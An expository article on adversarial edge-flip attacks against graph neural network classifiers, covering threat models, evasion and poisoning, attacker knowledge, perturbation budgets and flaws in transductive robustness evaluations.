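# Test-time attacks on graph structure: threat models, perturbation budgets and what an attack says about worst-case robustness

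## Graph classifiers and how a changed edge can mislead them

A test-time attack on graph structure changes a few edges of a graph, after a classifier has finished training, so that the classifier gives a wrong answer. The classifier is usually a graph neural network (GNN), which computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours. The edges determine which features the network combines, so changing an edge can change the result. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) published the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*. Dai, Li and colleagues (2018) followed within the year with *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data*. Both groups found that a handful of changes is often enough to mislead the classifier.

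### Graphs and the two classification tasks

A graph is a set of n nodes together with edges that join some pairs of them. Its adjacency matrix A is an n × n table in which the entry A_ij is 1 if an edge joins node i to node j and 0 otherwise. In an undirected graph, A_ij always equals A_ji. Each node usually also has a list of d numbers, its features, and these lists form the rows of an n × d matrix X. The pair G = (A, X) is the classifier's whole input. Adding or deleting an edge flips the entry A_ij (and also A_ji if the graph is undirected), so either change is called an edge flip. A set of edge flips is called a structural perturbation.

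Node classification assigns a label to every node in a single large graph. A common test case is Cora, a network of 2,708 papers joined by 5,429 citation links, where each paper's label is one of seven topics. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a graph convolutional network with the labels of only 20 papers per topic and used it to predict the rest from the words in each paper and the links between papers.

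Fraud detection has the same form, and fraudsters have a motive to tamper with the graph. *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) treats accounts as nodes and payments as edges, and trains networks to detect money laundering. Some of its tasks label payments rather than accounts. In more than half of the cases where one account pays another, it does so several times. A zero-one table can't record these payments individually, so the paper represents each one separately.

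Graph classification assigns a single label to each of many separate graphs. The standard application is in chemistry, where atoms are nodes, bonds are edges, and the label might be the function of a drug molecule. According to the review *Graph neural networks for materials science and chemistry* (2022), most tasks in those two fields concern whole graphs. The graphs can be tiny. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2017) used about 134,000 molecules with at most nine non-hydrogen atoms each.

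### Message passing, receptive fields and margins

Gilmer and colleagues also gave a common description, message passing, to a family of networks that had looked rather different on paper. Every node starts with its features as its representation. In each layer the network gathers, for every node, the current representations of the neighbours, combines them into one message, and uses that message to update the node's own representation. Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) does this with the formula

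$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

Here H^(l) holds one row per node, the node's representation after l layers, and H^(0) = X. The matrix Ã is A with ones on the diagonal, so that each node counts among its own neighbours, and D̃ is a diagonal matrix that records how many neighbours each node has under that convention. W^(l) is a matrix of weights that training sets, and σ is a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Written out for a single node v, the layer is a weighted sum:

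$$h_v^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{u \in N(v)\cup\{v\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}}\; h_u^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

where N(v) is the set of v's neighbours and d̃ is the neighbour count from D̃. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, simplify the weighted sum to a plain average over the node and its neighbours, which is easier to follow by hand. In both versions A enters at every layer, while the weights W are the same for all nodes.

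After one layer, a node's representation depends on its own features and those of its direct neighbours. By the second layer, the neighbours' representations already contain information from their own neighbours, so the reach grows to two steps, and after K layers it is K steps. The nodes within K steps of a node v are its K-hop neighbourhood, and the part of the graph that can influence v's prediction is its receptive field. The GCN that Kipf and Welling trained on Cora had two layers.

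An edge flip outside the receptive field does not change the prediction. However, an attacker who adds edges can enlarge the receptive field to include nodes that used to be far away, as Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Collective Robustness Certificates*. Some graph classifiers also have a much larger receptive field to begin with. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) study a model that spreads class scores by PageRank, along a random walk of unlimited length, where a few edges can affect every node.

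A graph classifier needs one more step, pooling (or readout), which merges the final representations of all the nodes into one vector for the whole graph. An ordinary classifier then maps this vector to a label. The usual pooling functions are the sum, the mean and the maximum, none of which depends on the order of the nodes. Xu and colleagues show that the mean preserves only the proportions of different kinds of node, and that the maximum preserves only which kinds are present.

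In either task the network ends with a score z_c for each class c and predicts the class with the highest score. If y is the correct class, the margin is

$$m = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c$$

The margin is positive when the prediction is correct and negative when it is wrong, so an attacker tries to push it below zero. Bojchevski and Günnemann compute the margin from the network's raw scores, while *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) defines it on the probabilities derived from those scores. Converting scores to probabilities keeps the classes in the same order, so the two margins have the same sign, but their sizes are not comparable.

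### A worked example with four accounts

In a small example, a graph has four accounts, with one edge between accounts 1 and 2, which are fraudulent, and another between accounts 3 and 4, which are honest. Each account has one feature, which is positive if its own behaviour looks fraudulent and negative if it looks honest. The features of accounts 1 to 4 are 1, 1, −2 and −8, respectively. The classifier is a simplified GCN layer with no trained weights or non-linear function, which replaces each account's feature with the plain average over the account and its neighbours. That average is the score for "fraudulent", and the score for "honest" is fixed at 0. The margin is therefore the average for a fraudulent account and minus the average for an honest one.

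The average for account 1 is (1 + 1)/2 = 1, so the classifier is right. The fraudster then makes one small payment to account 4, perhaps a long-established shop. This adds the edge 1–4, and the average becomes (1 + 1 − 8)/3 = −2. The margin falls from 1 to −2, so the account is classified as honest, although neither the features nor the classifier has changed.

The effect travels further if the classifier has two layers, which here means taking the averages of the averages.

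| Account | Feature | One layer, before | One layer, after | Two layers, before | Two layers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fraudulent) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1.33 |
| 2 (fraudulent) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 3 (honest) | −2 | −5 | −5 | −5 | −4 |
| 4 (honest) | −8 | −5 | −3 | −5 | −3.33 |

With two layers, the classifier also misclassifies account 2, even though that account made no new payment, because its first-layer value of 1 is now averaged with account 1's −2. The honest accounts keep their labels, but with smaller margins. If the task were to label the whole graph, mean pooling over the two-layer values would give −2 before the change and −2.29 after it.

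Kipf and Welling's weighting leads to the same two errors. Account 1 has a value of −1.93 after one layer, and account 2 has a value of −0.33 after two layers. The weighting also shifts account 2 from 1 to 0.91 in the first layer, because a neighbour's weight depends on how many neighbours that neighbour has.

The damage a new edge does depends on which node is at its other end and on how many existing neighbours dilute its effect. A payment to account 3 instead of account 4 would have lowered account 1's one-layer average only to 0, a tie. If account 1 had started with ten neighbours like account 2, the edge to account 4 would have left its average at (11 − 8)/12 = 0.25, still on the correct side.

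### How edges differ from pixels

Much of the theory of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause an error, was developed for images. A pixel's brightness can change by a small amount, so an attacker can use the gradient of the network's loss (its rate of change with respect to each input number) to find which small adjustments help. Zügner and colleagues pointed out that gradient methods designed for images do not suit graphs without modification, because an edge is either present or absent. Many later attacks get around this by allowing fractional edges during the search and rounding at the end.

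The number of candidates is also large. An undirected graph on n nodes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of nodes, and each pair is a possible flip. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs, of which only about 0.15% have an edge, so almost every possible flip is an addition. An attacker with a fast computer could try each flip on its own. But there are about 6.7 trillion ways to choose two flips, and a third flip multiplies that count by more than a million. Exhaustive search is therefore infeasible beyond very small changes, which is the main reason it is hard to prove that no harmful change exists.

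An image classifier labels each picture separately, so a test-time attacker who wants an error on one picture has to alter that picture. A node classifier labels all nodes from the same graph, so manipulating one node can change the label of another. Zügner and colleagues therefore distinguish the target, the node whose label the attacker wants to change, from the nodes the attacker can manipulate. They call it an influencer attack when the attacker cannot manipulate the target itself, as when a fraudster hijacks some accounts to disguise another. Account 2 in the example shows how this can work.

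In principle, drawing on many nodes could make a prediction steadier than drawing on a single node, or it could let errors cascade. An attacker who wants many errors at once is also constrained, because all the predictions share one graph. Schuchardt and colleagues note that one group of nodes may be misclassified only if a certain edge is present and another group only if it is absent, so the attacker cannot cause both sets of errors.

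### Evasion and poisoning

The example left the classifier as it was and changed its input. That is an evasion attack. A poisoning attack changes the data on which the model is then trained. Write f_θ for a network with parameters θ, G̃ for a perturbed graph, and Φ(G) for the admissible set, all the perturbed graphs that the attacker is allowed to produce (usually those within a budget of so many edge flips). Let L_atk be a loss that grows as the predictions get worse, and L_train the loss that training minimises. Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, set the two problems next to each other in essentially this form:

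$$\text{Evasion:}\quad \max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde G)\big), \qquad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(G)\big)$$

$$\text{Poisoning:}\quad \max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(G)} L_{\text{atk}}\big(f_{\theta}(\tilde G)\big), \qquad \theta = \arg\min_{\theta'} L_{\text{train}}\big(f_{\theta'}(\tilde G)\big)$$

The formulas differ only by a tilde in the training term. Under evasion, the parameters come from the clean graph and stay fixed during the search, so the attacker can test a candidate G̃ with one pass through the network. Under poisoning, every candidate leads to different parameters, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the network to test it. For this reason, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, call evasion the easier setting for the attacker.

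A perturbation that works in one setting, training or test time, may do little in the other. Günnemann's survey chapter in *Graph Neural Networks* describes a poisoning experiment that he ran with Zügner, in which they added and deleted edges. Networks trained on the perturbed graph did badly even when tested on the clean graph, while networks trained on the clean graph lost hardly any accuracy when tested on the perturbed one.

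Erdogan and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on the same GCN, with a budget of 5% of the edges. On Cora, evasion lowered accuracy from 78% to 41%, and poisoning lowered it to 46%. When the team added the test papers to the graph only after training, evasion lowered accuracy from 75% to 42%, but poisoning lowered it only to 68%. On PubMed, a larger citation network with a much smaller share of labelled papers, poisoning did more damage than evasion, leaving accuracy at 12% compared with 41%. A model's robustness to one kind of attack is therefore poor evidence of its robustness to the other.

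Whether evasion or poisoning is the realistic problem depends on how the model is used. In the standard Cora set-up, the test papers are part of the graph during training, which is called transductive learning. Zügner and colleagues argued that fixed parameters make little sense there, because whoever runs the model would train it on the already manipulated graph. Evasion fits the inductive case, in which a trained model is applied to nodes or whole graphs that were absent from training. For example, a bank may train a detector on last year's payments and run it on this year's. Heijmans and colleagues therefore keep the parameters fixed while their attacker redirects payments.

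## What a test-time threat model assumes about the attacker

A test-time threat model assumes that the network's parameters are fixed. It also states the attacker's goal, what the attacker knows and which parts of the graph the attacker can change. Two attacks on the same network and data can measure different things if they differ on one of these points.

### One node, many nodes or a whole graph

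The attacker's narrowest goal is to make the model misclassify one node, as when a fraudster wants a single account to pass as honest. Zügner and colleagues' attack, Nettack, takes one target node and searches for the permitted graph that most favours some wrong class over the node's original class.

A broader goal is to cause errors on as many nodes as possible. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) treats both goals as one problem, in which the attacker picks edge flips that maximise a loss over a set T of attacked nodes. If T contains one node, the attack is often called local. If T contains all the test nodes, the attack is global, and one perturbed graph has to cause all the errors. "Local" and "global" describe the goal here, so a global attack may still have to respect a limit on changes at each node.

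The choice affects how many errors an evaluation counts. With Φ(G) again the admissible set,

$$\sum_{v \in T} \max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(G)} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(\tilde G)_v \neq y_v\big] \;\ge\; \max_{\tilde G \in \Phi(G)} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(\tilde G)_v \neq y_v\big]$$

On the left, the attacker may choose a different graph for each node, while on the right they must choose one graph for all nodes. With the four accounts from the earlier example, the one-layer classifier and an attacker who may flip one edge, adding the edge 1–4 makes account 1 look honest and adding 2–4 does the same for account 2, but no single flip does both. The left side is therefore two errors and the right side is one. Robust accuracy, the share of test cases that stay correct under every admissible graph, corresponds to the left side and is 50%, whereas even a perfect global attack would leave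 accuracy at 75%.

Graph classification avoids this complication, because each graph is a separate test case with its own label. Dai and colleagues tested this setting on 15,000 random graphs, where the classifier had to predict whether a graph had one, two or three connected components.

Attackers also differ in the error they want. For an error of any kind, some wrong class has to overtake the correct class y, which is the same as a negative margin. An attacker who wants a particular class t needs more, because t has to beat every other class:

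$$\text{any error: } \max_{c \neq y} z_c > z_y \qquad\qquad \text{chosen class: } z_t > \max_{c \neq t} z_c$$

An attack that forces a chosen wrong class also causes a misclassification, so a prediction that withstands every attempt to change it withstands attempts to change it to a particular class. With only two classes, the two goals are the same. Papers use "targeted" in different senses. Dai and colleagues call an attack "non-targeted" if any wrong class will do, whereas *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack "targeted" if it aims at chosen nodes. Nettack aims at chosen nodes but accepts any wrong class, so it is non-targeted in the first sense and targeted in the second.

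When an evaluation attacks nodes one at a time, the evaluators must also choose which nodes to target. Zügner and colleagues chose 40 correctly classified nodes per run: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest and 20 at random. Many later papers copied this method. Ngo and colleagues object that it may leave out nodes with many neighbours, which tend to resist attack, and so make attacks look stronger than they are. Their own set of 50 includes the ten correctly classified nodes with the most neighbours and the ten with the fewest.

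### Levels of knowledge

Dai and colleagues rank four levels of knowledge, from the most to the least:

- White-box: the attacker has all information about the classifier, including its parameters and gradients.
- Black-box with confidences: the attacker can submit graphs and read how confident the classifier is in its prediction.
- Black-box with labels only: the attacker can submit graphs but learns only the predicted class.
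- Restricted black-box: the attacker can query the classifier on some samples, but has to alter other samples without any query on them.

An attacker with more knowledge can always use a method that requires less, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as damaging as the best possible black-box attack on the same admissible set.

Actual algorithms do not always follow that order. In the experiment with disconnected pieces, Dai and colleagues' white-box method flipped the edges with the largest gradients. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, it lowered the accuracy of a network with two rounds of message passing from 93% to 69%. A genetic search that used only confidences lowered it to 40%, and a reinforcement-learning method that used only labels to 43%. Both black-box methods beat the white-box one in all twelve combinations of graph size and network depth. Dai and colleagues suspect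 the cause is the pooling step, which spreads the gradient over all the nodes and makes most edges look alike.

The three methods performed about equally well when the task was to classify papers in Cora and the attacker could delete one edge near the target. They lowered accuracy from 81.0% to between 71.2% and 71.3%, and trying every permitted deletion lowered it to 70.7%. So the white-box attacker had a poor search method on the pieces task, and the predictions that survived its attack were not evidence of a robust network. Akhondzadeh and colleagues report a similar result with much stronger attacks. Their black-box search lowered accuracy by an additional 11% or so on average compared with the best earlier attack, which used gradients.

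The names of the levels don't reliably indicate what an attacker knows. *PEANUT* (2026) uses "restricted black-box" for an attacker who can read the model's final output for every node, which is close to Dai and colleagues' black-box attacker with access to confidences. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* (2022), a black-box attacker knows nothing about the model but may have the graph and the training labels. Ngo and colleagues would call that attacker grey-box. The grey-box attacker in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* (2026) knows much less. This attacker knows that a GNN monitors the network, but doesn't know which features it uses or how it builds the graph, and never sees a prediction.

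### Surrogates and attacks without queries

"Grey-box" usually means that the attacker has the data but not the model. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) gives citation networks as a plausible case, because anyone can look up the papers, their links and their topics, while a company may keep its classifier private. The attacker trains a substitute model, called a surrogate, on the public data and uses its gradients to search for damaging edge flips. The attacker then makes the same flips in the real graph and hopes that they transfer, meaning they also mislead the real model (the victim).

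Zügner and colleagues used a very simple surrogate, a two-layer GCN without its non-linear function. Its class scores are

$$Z = \hat A^2 X W, \qquad \hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}$$

with a single weight matrix W, so the attacker can quickly compute the exact effect of any one flip on the surrogate. The changes transferred well. On Cora-ML, a variant of Cora, the share of target nodes that an ordinary GCN classified correctly fell from 90% to 1%. For a column network, which has a different design, it fell from 84% to 17%. These are poisoning results, since both networks trained again on the perturbed graph.

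Ngo and colleagues also used surrogates to attack fixed models. One edge flip, chosen on a surrogate, made a GCN misclassify up to 32% of the target papers in Cora, all of which it had classified correctly before. With GNNGuard, a defence against such attacks, the figure was about 8%.

An attacker without the training data may still be able to build a surrogate. The attacker in *Dagger* (2026) does not know the victim's architecture or how it was trained, and can only query it for predicted labels. The attacker uses these labels to try to build a copy of the victim, within a budget of 5% of the victim's training graph. If the copy behaves like the victim, the attacker could use it as a surrogate to find harmful edges.

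*Blackknife* (Gao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) attacks heterogeneous graphs, which have several types of node and edge, such as papers, authors and the links between them. For each target, the attacker sees only the edges that touch it, its true label, and the raw features of the target, its neighbours and a limited pool of possible new neighbours. The attacker never queries the victim model or uses its outputs, even to tune the attack. Dai and colleagues' restricted black-box attacker has more access, because it may still query other samples.

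The attack begins by merging the visible edges of all the targets into one small graph and training a surrogate on it. Each possible deletion or addition then receives a weight between 0 and 1, which the attack adjusts by gradient steps to push the surrogate towards any wrong class. Finally, the attack turns the highest weights into actual changes, under a rewiring rule that pairs every deletion with an addition of the same type. If ΔE⁻ᵣ and ΔE⁺ᵣ are the deleted and added edges of type r, the rule is

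$$|\Delta E_r^-| = |\Delta E_r^+| \quad \text{for every type } r$$

Under this rule, a paper that loses a link to one author gains a link to another, so its number of authors stays the same. A monitor that only counts each target's edges would not detect the swap. But the authors' edge counts do change, since the old author loses an edge and the new author gains one.

With up to three such pairs per target, or six edge changes, the attack succeeded between 54% and 84% of the time across three datasets and five types of network. With one pair, it succeeded between 24% and 58% of the time. On a dataset of research papers, random rewiring with the same budget succeeded 52.5 percentage points less often, so the choice of edges mattered a good deal.

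A query-free attack can still require the attacker to know a lot. Gao and colleagues trained the surrogate with the true labels of all the targets, which made up 10% of the nodes of the type under attack. A fraudster knows the true label of his own account but is unlikely to know those of a tenth of a bank's customers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method is of limited use to an attacker who can observe only a few targets.

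### Attacker nodes and target nodes

Whatever the attacker knows, somebody has to make the changes, and real attackers control only part of a graph. Zügner and colleagues express this with a set 𝒜 of attacker nodes. If A is the original adjacency matrix and A′ the perturbed one, then

$$A'_{uv} \neq A_{uv} \;\Rightarrow\; u \in \mathcal{A} \ \text{or}\ v \in \mathcal{A}$$

Every changed edge must touch an attacker node, but its other end can be any node in the graph. This assumption is more realistic for payments or web links, which don't need the recipient's consent, than for friendships, which usually do.

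In a direct attack, 𝒜 contains only the target, while in an influencer attack, also called an influence attack, 𝒜 excludes it. To compare the two, Zügner and colleagues used either the target or five of its neighbours, chosen at random, as attacker nodes. The attacker could change both edges and features, with a budget equal to the target's number of neighbours plus two. The table gives the share of targets that a GCN still classified correctly after retraining.

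| Dataset | Clean graph | Direct attack | Influence attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML (papers) | 90% | 1% | 67% |
| Citeseer (papers) | 88% | 2% | 62% |
| PolBlogs (political blogs) | 93% | 6% | 86% |

Influence attacks also worked against fixed parameters, but again less well than direct ones, because of how message passing works. A direct attack changes which nodes the target averages over, while an influence attack changes only a neighbour's representation, which the target then averages with everything else it receives.

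Influence attacks also need more knowledge of the graph. Zügner and colleagues gave the attacker only the part of Cora closest to the target and then retrained the network on the full perturbed graph. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker had seen 10% of the graph, but an influence attack needed about 75%.

In computer security, a close counterpart to the set of attacker nodes is the set of computers an attacker has compromised. *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks* assumes that the attacker fully controls a few such computers but cannot tamper with the software that records traffic and turns it into a graph. The attacker can add nodes by contacting outside devices that are new to the network or by compromising more computers inside it. These changes must leave the underlying attack fully effective, since traffic that evades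 detection but does no harm is useless to the attacker.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) allows only injection, in which the attacker adds new nodes without changing existing ones. Many other evaluations let the attacker rewrite any edge. The survey *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) warns that a real adversary may not be able to do this. It describes robustness as a central concern where opponents actively adapt, as in fraud and security, and a more theoretical one elsewhere.

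### How a model can memorise the clean graph

A test-time threat model assumes that the model stays fixed while its input changes. Zügner and colleagues call this unrealistic in transductive learning, where the training graph already contains the test nodes. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out another problem in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*. If the attack comes after training, the defender has already had the clean graph and can keep a copy.

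Their argument starts from any trained network f_θ and the clean graph G. Build a second model f̃_θ that discards whatever graph it receives and runs f_θ on the stored copy of G:

$$\tilde f_\theta(\tilde G) = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } \tilde G \in \Phi(G)$$

No edge flip can change a prediction of this model. Write L_0/1 for the number of errors on the test nodes in the clean graph, and L_adv for the largest number of errors on any graph in Φ(G). Then

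$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_\theta) = L_{0/1}(\tilde f_\theta) = L_{0/1}(f_\theta)$$

The new model is perfectly robust and exactly as accurate as the old one. Moreover, no other defence can beat it. An attacker is normally free to change nothing, so G itself belongs to Φ(G), and every network makes at least as many errors under attack as on the clean graph. If θ* gives the fewest clean errors, it follows that

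$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde f_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L_{0/1}(f_\theta) \;\le\; \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta)$$

The right-hand side is the objective of adversarial training, which trains a network on graphs perturbed by a new attack at each step. A model that uses a stored copy of the graph does at least as well on this objective. A stronger attack would not reveal the stored copy, and a certificate would correctly confirm that the predictions cannot change. The flaw is in the evaluation, because only the attacker's edges are new at test time.

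Nobody would deploy such a model, but Gosch and colleagues found that ordinary training methods can produce something close to it. Several earlier defences combined adversarial training with self-training, in which a first network learns from the labelled nodes of the clean graph and then predicts labels for all the other nodes, including the test nodes. A second network trains on these predictions as if they were true labels, so information about the clean test graph leaks into it.

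Gosch and colleagues applied this recipe to GPRGNN, a network that learns how much weight to give to nodes at each distance. Its accuracy on Cora was 82.0% on the clean graph and between 80.6% and 81.7% under four different attacks, each allowed as many edge changes as the graph had edges. By their account, the network had learned to rely on each node's own features and had memorised which predicted label went with which features. A GCN, which cannot reweight distances, lost accuracy rapidly under the same adversarial training. For the GCN, most of the robustness that an earlier paper had credited to adversarial training came from self-training, and adversarial training alone could reduce robustness. The eight earlier works on adversarial training for GNNs that Gosch and colleagues list are all transductive.

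This undermines claims that a model is robust much more than claims that it is vulnerable. If flipping an edge makes a fixed GCN misclassify a paper in Cora, that prediction is not robust to that flip, regardless of what the model's owner might have stored.

### Testing on nodes the model has never seen

Gosch and colleagues propose to test inductively instead, keeping the test nodes out of the training graph. For most of their datasets, they draw 20 labelled nodes per class for training and another 20 per class for validation, and set aside 10% of all nodes for the test. The rest serve as unlabelled training nodes. Only after training do they add the test nodes and their edges, and the attacker then perturbs the enlarged graph. If G′ is that graph and I is the set of new nodes, the quantity of interest is

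$$\mathbb{E}_{G'}\left[\max_{\tilde G' \in \Phi(G')} \sum_{v \in I} \mathbf{1}\big[f_\theta(\tilde G')_v \neq y_v\big]\right]$$

The expectation is over the ways the graph might grow. A stored copy of the training graph does not help here, because it does not contain the nodes in I.

Under this protocol, GPRGNN no longer looks invulnerable. With adversarial training and self-training, its accuracy on Cora fell from 79.9% to 66.3% under an attack with a budget of 25% of the edges. In the transductive test, its accuracy after the same attack at the same percentage was 81.6%. The comparison is not exact, because the transductive network had trained against larger perturbations. The defence still has some effect, since the same attack lowered an ordinary GCN from 79.9% to 44.1%.

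Even in an inductive test, a defender could memorize the training part of the graph. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also use an inductive split, and note that such a defender can easily reverse an edge flip between two training nodes. Their improved search therefore concentrates on flips that involve at least one node under attack.

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* had combined the inductive protocol with evasion before 2023, and *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* had argued that evasion requires it, since the attacker may change the test graph after training. Ngo and colleagues still use a transductive test in 2026, although they report evasion and poisoning side by side.

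*Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) concedes that the transductive set-up is flawed but uses it for a reason other than convenience. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a guaranteed probability, and it uses a group of calibration nodes to decide how large the set must be. In an inductive test, the attacker's edges also affect the calibration nodes through message passing, so the robust version of the method does not easily extend to that setting.

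Graph classification usually escapes the problem, because the test graphs are separate objects that play no part in training.

### The case for a white-box attacker

Gosch and colleagues give their attacker perfect knowledge of the model and the data. Ngo and colleagues call white-box access "a strong but often unrealistic assumption" and build their benchmark around attackers and defenders who do not know each other's models or strategies. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* also objects to evaluations that ignore what real attackers can do. The white-box attacker is indeed hard to justify as a description of criminals. An attacker who cannot see any predictions is probably closer to the usual case, and Gosch and colleagues themselves say that malicious actors could not directly use their white-box methods.

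Zügner and colleagues justify full knowledge differently, as a way to analyse the worst case. The definition of robust accuracy supports this, because it depends on the classifier and Φ(G) but not on the attacker's knowledge. If Φ(G) contains a graph that causes an error, the prediction is not robust, whether somebody finds that graph through gradients, queries or luck. The model's owner has the parameters and can use them to search for such a graph, so white-box access is useful for measuring robustness whether or not a fraudster has it too.

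The objection is stronger if the question is how much damage a particular attacker is likely to do. Dai and colleagues provide a rough measure by comparing an attacker who could not query the model on the test samples with an exhaustive search over permitted single-edge deletions. On Cora, the exhaustive search lowered accuracy from 80.2% to 70.8%, and the attacker without queries lowered it to 75.0%, a little over half of the possible damage. On a graph of e-commerce transactions with 2.4 million nodes, the exhaustive search lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.9%, and the attacker without queries achieved more than nine-tenths of that drop. Keeping the model secret therefore gave some protection on Cora but very little on the transaction graph. An attacker may also get around secrecy through a leak, a surrogate model or a stolen copy.

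Unrealistic assumptions about reach are a more serious fault because they change Φ(G). An evaluation that lets a fraudster rewrite payments between strangers includes graphs the fraudster could never produce, so its worst case may be impossible. For the intrusion detector, a cautious test would assume the attacker has full knowledge of the model but allow only the connections that the compromised computers can make.

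## How budgets count changes to edges

A threat model has to state exactly which perturbed graphs belong to the admissible set Φ(G), because that set determines what an evaluation measures. The set is defined by which edges the attacker can change and a budget for changing them. Papers express the budget in several ways, and "5% of the edges" can mean ten times as many flips in one paper as in another.

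### Fixed edges, fragile edges and two budgets

Bojchevski and Günnemann start from a directed graph with nodes V and edges E. They call an existing edge fixed if the attacker cannot touch it, and write E_f for the set of fixed edges. A fragile edge is a pair of nodes for which the attacker decides whether an edge exists, whether or not the clean graph has one there. The attacker picks a subset F₊ of the fragile edges F to include, and all other fragile edges are absent. The admissible set is then

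$$\Phi(G) = \left\{ (V, \tilde E) \;:\; \begin{array}{l} \tilde E = E_f \cup F_+ \ \text{ with } F_+ \subseteq F \\[2pt] |\tilde E \setminus E| + |E \setminus \tilde E| \le B \\[2pt] |\tilde E^v \setminus E^v| + |E^v \setminus \tilde E^v| \le b_v \ \text{ for every node } v \end{array} \right\}$$

The second line is the global budget, which caps the number of added edges plus the number of deleted edges at B. The third line applies the same count to E^v, the edges that start at node v, and caps it at a local budget b_v. Keeping a fragile edge that already existed does not count toward either budget.

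More limited attackers are special cases. If every existing edge is fixed (E_f = E) and the fragile edges are absent pairs, the attacker can only add edges. If no edge is fixed and the fragile edges are exactly the existing ones (F = E), the attacker can only delete edges. For the attacker nodes from the previous section, every pair that touches an attacker node is fragile, and all other existing edges are fixed. The fragile set can also represent uncertainty without an attacker, such as links the data's owner is unsure about.

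The two sets have to cover all the existing edges between them, because an edge in neither set would be missing from every perturbed graph. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving*, avoid this by dropping the fixed set and requiring

$$E \setminus F \;\subseteq\; \tilde E \;\subseteq\; E \cup F$$

so that any existing edge outside F simply stays. They also apply the local budget to a node's incoming edges, where Bojchevski and Günnemann apply it to the outgoing ones. The reason is the model. Liu and colleagues study networks that gather messages along incoming edges, while the PageRank walk in the earlier paper leaves a node by its outgoing edges. In both cases the limit applies to the edges through which a node receives information. In an undirected graph, one flip uses up a unit of local budget at both of its ends.

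### Why one flip can count as two

Most attack papers write the global budget with the adjacency matrix instead of edge sets. The L0 norm of a matrix, written ‖·‖₀, is its number of non-zero entries, so ‖Ã − A‖₀ is the number of entries that differ between the perturbed matrix Ã and the clean one. In an undirected graph, adding the edge 1–4 changes both A₁₄ and A₄₁, and the norm is 2. An attacker with Δ flips therefore satisfies

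$$\|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta$$

which is how Mujkanovic and colleagues write it. Geisler and colleagues write Δ without the 2, but for undirected graphs they use only one triangle of the matrix, where each pair appears once. Zügner and colleagues get the same result by summing over pairs with u < v. All three allow Δ flips.

Double counting also affects the reported number of edges. *PEANUT* lists 10,556 edges for Cora, about twice the usual 5,429. Cora-ML has 7,981 edges in Zügner and colleagues' version, so 5% is 399 edges. Gosch and colleagues give the figure as 798 changes, which matches 5% of the 15,962 non-zero entries in the adjacency matrix. Conversely, a limit of 399 applied by mistake to the full symmetric matrix would allow only 199 flips, because each flip changes two entries. Readers comparing two results at "5%" have to check which count each paper used.

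### Four conventions on one graph

The simplest budget is a fixed number of flips. In their attacks on single nodes, Akhondzadeh and colleagues allow between one and ten.

For attacks on many nodes at once, the budget is commonly a share of all edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues use budgets of up to 15%, which is 1,197 flips on Cora-ML. Their summary score excludes budgets that push accuracy below that of a network using only the node features, since the defender would then do better to ignore the graph.

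A third convention takes a percentage of the edges that touch the attacked nodes, so the budget does not grow with the rest of the graph. Gosch and colleagues take a percentage of half the sum of the attacked nodes' degrees (a node's degree is its number of neighbours). Akhondzadeh and colleagues take a percentage of all edges with at least one end among the attacked nodes, which is a larger number because most of those edges have their other end outside the attacked set. Read literally, their written constraint would halve this budget because it sums over the whole matrix, but their text and algorithm both allow the full number of flips.

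Attacks on a single node often set the budget as a percentage of the target's degree. With a budget of 70%, an attack on a node with ten neighbours can flip up to seven edges. Mujkanovic and colleagues try budgets of up to 200%. Zügner and colleagues also base the budget on the target's degree, setting it to the degree plus two.

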